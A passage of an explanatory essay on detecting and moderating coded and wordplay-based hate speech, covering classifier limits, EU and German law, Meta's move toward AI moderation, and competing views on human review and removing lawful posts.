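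Ferrando and colleagues expected users' profiles to help, since reclaiming a slur depends on who is speaking. But when teams submitted entries both with and without profiles, more than half did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many profiles contained only generic text such as "Music lover". These results are a reason to be cautious about the Oversight Board's suggestion to use profiles as a signal. A profile containing "I am a transphobe" is very informative, but few users describe themselves so plainly.

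People who quote abuse to oppose it face a similar risk. In earlier tests, Llama 3 misclassified nearly all the counter-speech in HateCheck, and several commercial services flagged large shares of harmless posts. A broader system would be more likely to flag people who criticise a word like *Krimigrant*.

Satirists use many of the same devices as hateful writers. *Murksel*, the blend that mocks Angela Merkel, isn't hate speech under the UN definition, but a classifier that learned to associate blends with hate speech could flag it. The Croatian video came from an online platform that had already been the subject of a parliamentary debate about satire. The Oversight Board thought this was one of several reasons for specialists to examine the video, but the Board didn't accept that the comic form made the attack harmless.

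Some people disguise their words to protect themselves. Firoozfar and colleagues give the example of TikTok, where a search for "pornstar" returned no results and a creator wrote the term in emojis instead. Their list of disguises, which helped language models find coded posts, deliberately leaves out the writer's purpose and the topic. A system that uses the list can treat a coded insult and a coded post about the writer's own self-harm the same way. Deleting the second post could cut someone off from support. None of these studies measures how often that happens, but the risk is a strong reason not to delete posts just because they are coded.

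### What EU and German law require

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how platforms must handle illegal content, but leaves most of the definition of illegal hate speech to other laws, including those of each member state. Four of its rules matter most here:

- **Monitoring.** Governments can't require platforms to check every post for illegal content.
- **Reports.** Platforms must let people report illegal posts and must handle the reports promptly and carefully. A platform that knows about an illegal post and doesn't act quickly can become liable for it. A report establishes this knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.
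- **Explanations.** A platform that removes a post must normally tell the writer why, and whether it used automation.
- **Complaints.** Users can challenge a decision to remove a post or to leave a reported one up. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and software can't decide alone. Small companies are generally exempt from this rule.

The complaints rule began to apply to Facebook in August 2023, a few months after the Polish post appeared. Meta closed the appeals in that case without human review, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule today.

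In Germany, section 130 of the Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred or violence against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups. It also covers insults that attack the human dignity of such groups, if they are likely to disturb the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years. Until 2024, the Network Enforcement Act gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts, and generally seven days for other illegal posts. The EU rules have replaced these deadlines.

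Wordplay is especially hard to prosecute because it is often ambiguous. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in a 1995 decision about the slogan "soldiers are murderers" that courts must give convincing reasons for rejecting a statement's lawful meanings before punishing someone for an unlawful one. The altered proverb about the foreign that "lies so near" has several lawful meanings, and even the hostile one is probably a lawful opinion.

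What happens to most creative hate speech, then, depends on the platform's own rules. EU law lets platforms ban lawful posts, but they must consider users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce the ban.

### Fewer rules and more automation at Meta

Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, for instance letting users call gay or transgender people mentally ill. It also said its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*, the Board later objected to how Meta made the changes but agreed with its decision to leave up two videos about transgender people.

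Waiting for reports should reduce the number of harmless posts that software removes. But it also makes the handling of reports more important, and both of the Board's wordplay cases went wrong at that stage.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years to find severe violations such as scams and illegal content. The new tools use large language models, and Meta planned to rely less on outside moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline is a little misleading, because the 90% refers to the review workload for certain types of content, not to all reviewers (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of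 content moderation with AI*, 2026).

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's moderation systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who called human reviewers "essential for making these nuanced decisions". Some teams had lost half their staff, and employees said users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

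Little public data exists to test these complaints. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) gives figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase may only mean that the group heard about more cases, and the figures don't show how many of the accounts broke the rules or whether AI made the decisions.

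### The case for letting software decide

The main argument for automatic decisions is the volume of posts. Even the 57,500 flagged posts in the opening example would take 60 people an eight-hour day to review, and the largest platforms receive far more than a million posts. If a platform can't pay for that much review but still leaves every decision to people, a lot of reported hate speech will go unread. Ten of the twelve reports about the Polish post never reached a reviewer.

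Automation could also spare people some very unpleasant work. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa paid its staff very little and faced accusations of mistreating them.

Meta also says that its new systems are better than people. On average, they make 13% fewer mistakes and find 10% more violations. That is a serious argument for using them on routine posts, but an average reveals little about wordplay. Suppose moderators judge 10,000 posts, of which 500 contain wordplay:

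| | Mistakes on 9,500 routine posts | Mistakes on 500 wordplay posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950 | 150 | 1,100 |
| AI | 707 | 250 | 957 |

The AI in this example makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but it gets 50% of the wordplay wrong, compared with 30% for people. The real pattern could just as easily favour the AI. Nobody can tell until Meta publishes separate results for hate speech, for each language and for indirect attacks.

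### The case for keeping people in charge

Others want software to support moderators rather than replace them. In the Polish case, the Oversight Board urged Meta to develop classifiers that find possible attacks on LGBTQ+ people and send them to human reviewers. It also wanted better training and a group of specialists for difficult posts, because the people handling appeals often seemed no more expert than those who made the first decision.

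Under this approach, software could still act alone in simple cases. Once a specialist has judged a post, a program can apply the decision to exact copies, unless the new poster has added a comment that changes the meaning. It can also rank reports and group similar ones, as long as a new wave of reports reopens the case. For unfamiliar wording, a language model could suggest an explanation. A reviewer who didn't know why the cartoon rats left on a tractor could then learn about the events of 1995 before deciding. But reviewers might trust an explanation that is confidently worded but wrong, and none of the studies discussed here tests whether such help improves their decisions.

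Civil-society groups add that cuts to moderation staff can hurt people far from a company's headquarters. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that weak moderation in the Global South can turn online abuse into offline persecution. It cites X as a warning. One organisation found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men on X rose by 58% after the company changed owners and cut its safety teams. This figure is imperfect evidence because word counts are unreliable for the same reasons as keyword filters, and because the comparison can't separate the effect of the staff cuts from that of X's new policies, such as restoring suspended accounts.

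### The case against removing lawful posts

A third view is that platforms should remove much less lawful speech, whoever makes the decision. Ferrando and colleagues cite the legal scholar Nadine Strossen, whose 2018 book *Hate* recommends resisting hate "with free speech, not censorship". On this view, replying to a hostile proverb is better than deleting it, because a reply exposes what the proverb implies and doesn't require a company to decide which opinions people may hint at.

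The high number of false flags strengthens this argument, because most of the people affected by a broad filter have done nothing wrong. The vagueness of indirect hate also strengthens it, because a rule against implied attacks is harder for users to follow than a list of banned words. International human rights law protects even "deeply offensive" expression, and a state that restricts speech must have clear rules and use the mildest measure that works.

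The Oversight Board takes these standards seriously but gives companies more freedom than governments to restrict speech. It didn't expect the Croatian video to cause imminent harm, and it has said similar bans would raise concerns if a government imposed them. It still supported removal because the video compared an ethnic group to rats in a region with a recent war. Many of its members also thought such posts silence the people they attack. The Board considered labels, warning screens and reduced distribution, but decided these milder measures wouldn't prevent the harm that builds up when a platform leaves many such posts online.

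Much of the disagreement therefore concerns lawful posts whose meaning is uncertain. The Board asks whether people would reasonably understand that a post refers to a group. In the Croatian case, hundreds of reports and many comments showed that they did. The tweet about the foreign that "lies so near" is harder to judge, and a moderator would have to check who posted it and how readers responded before removing it.
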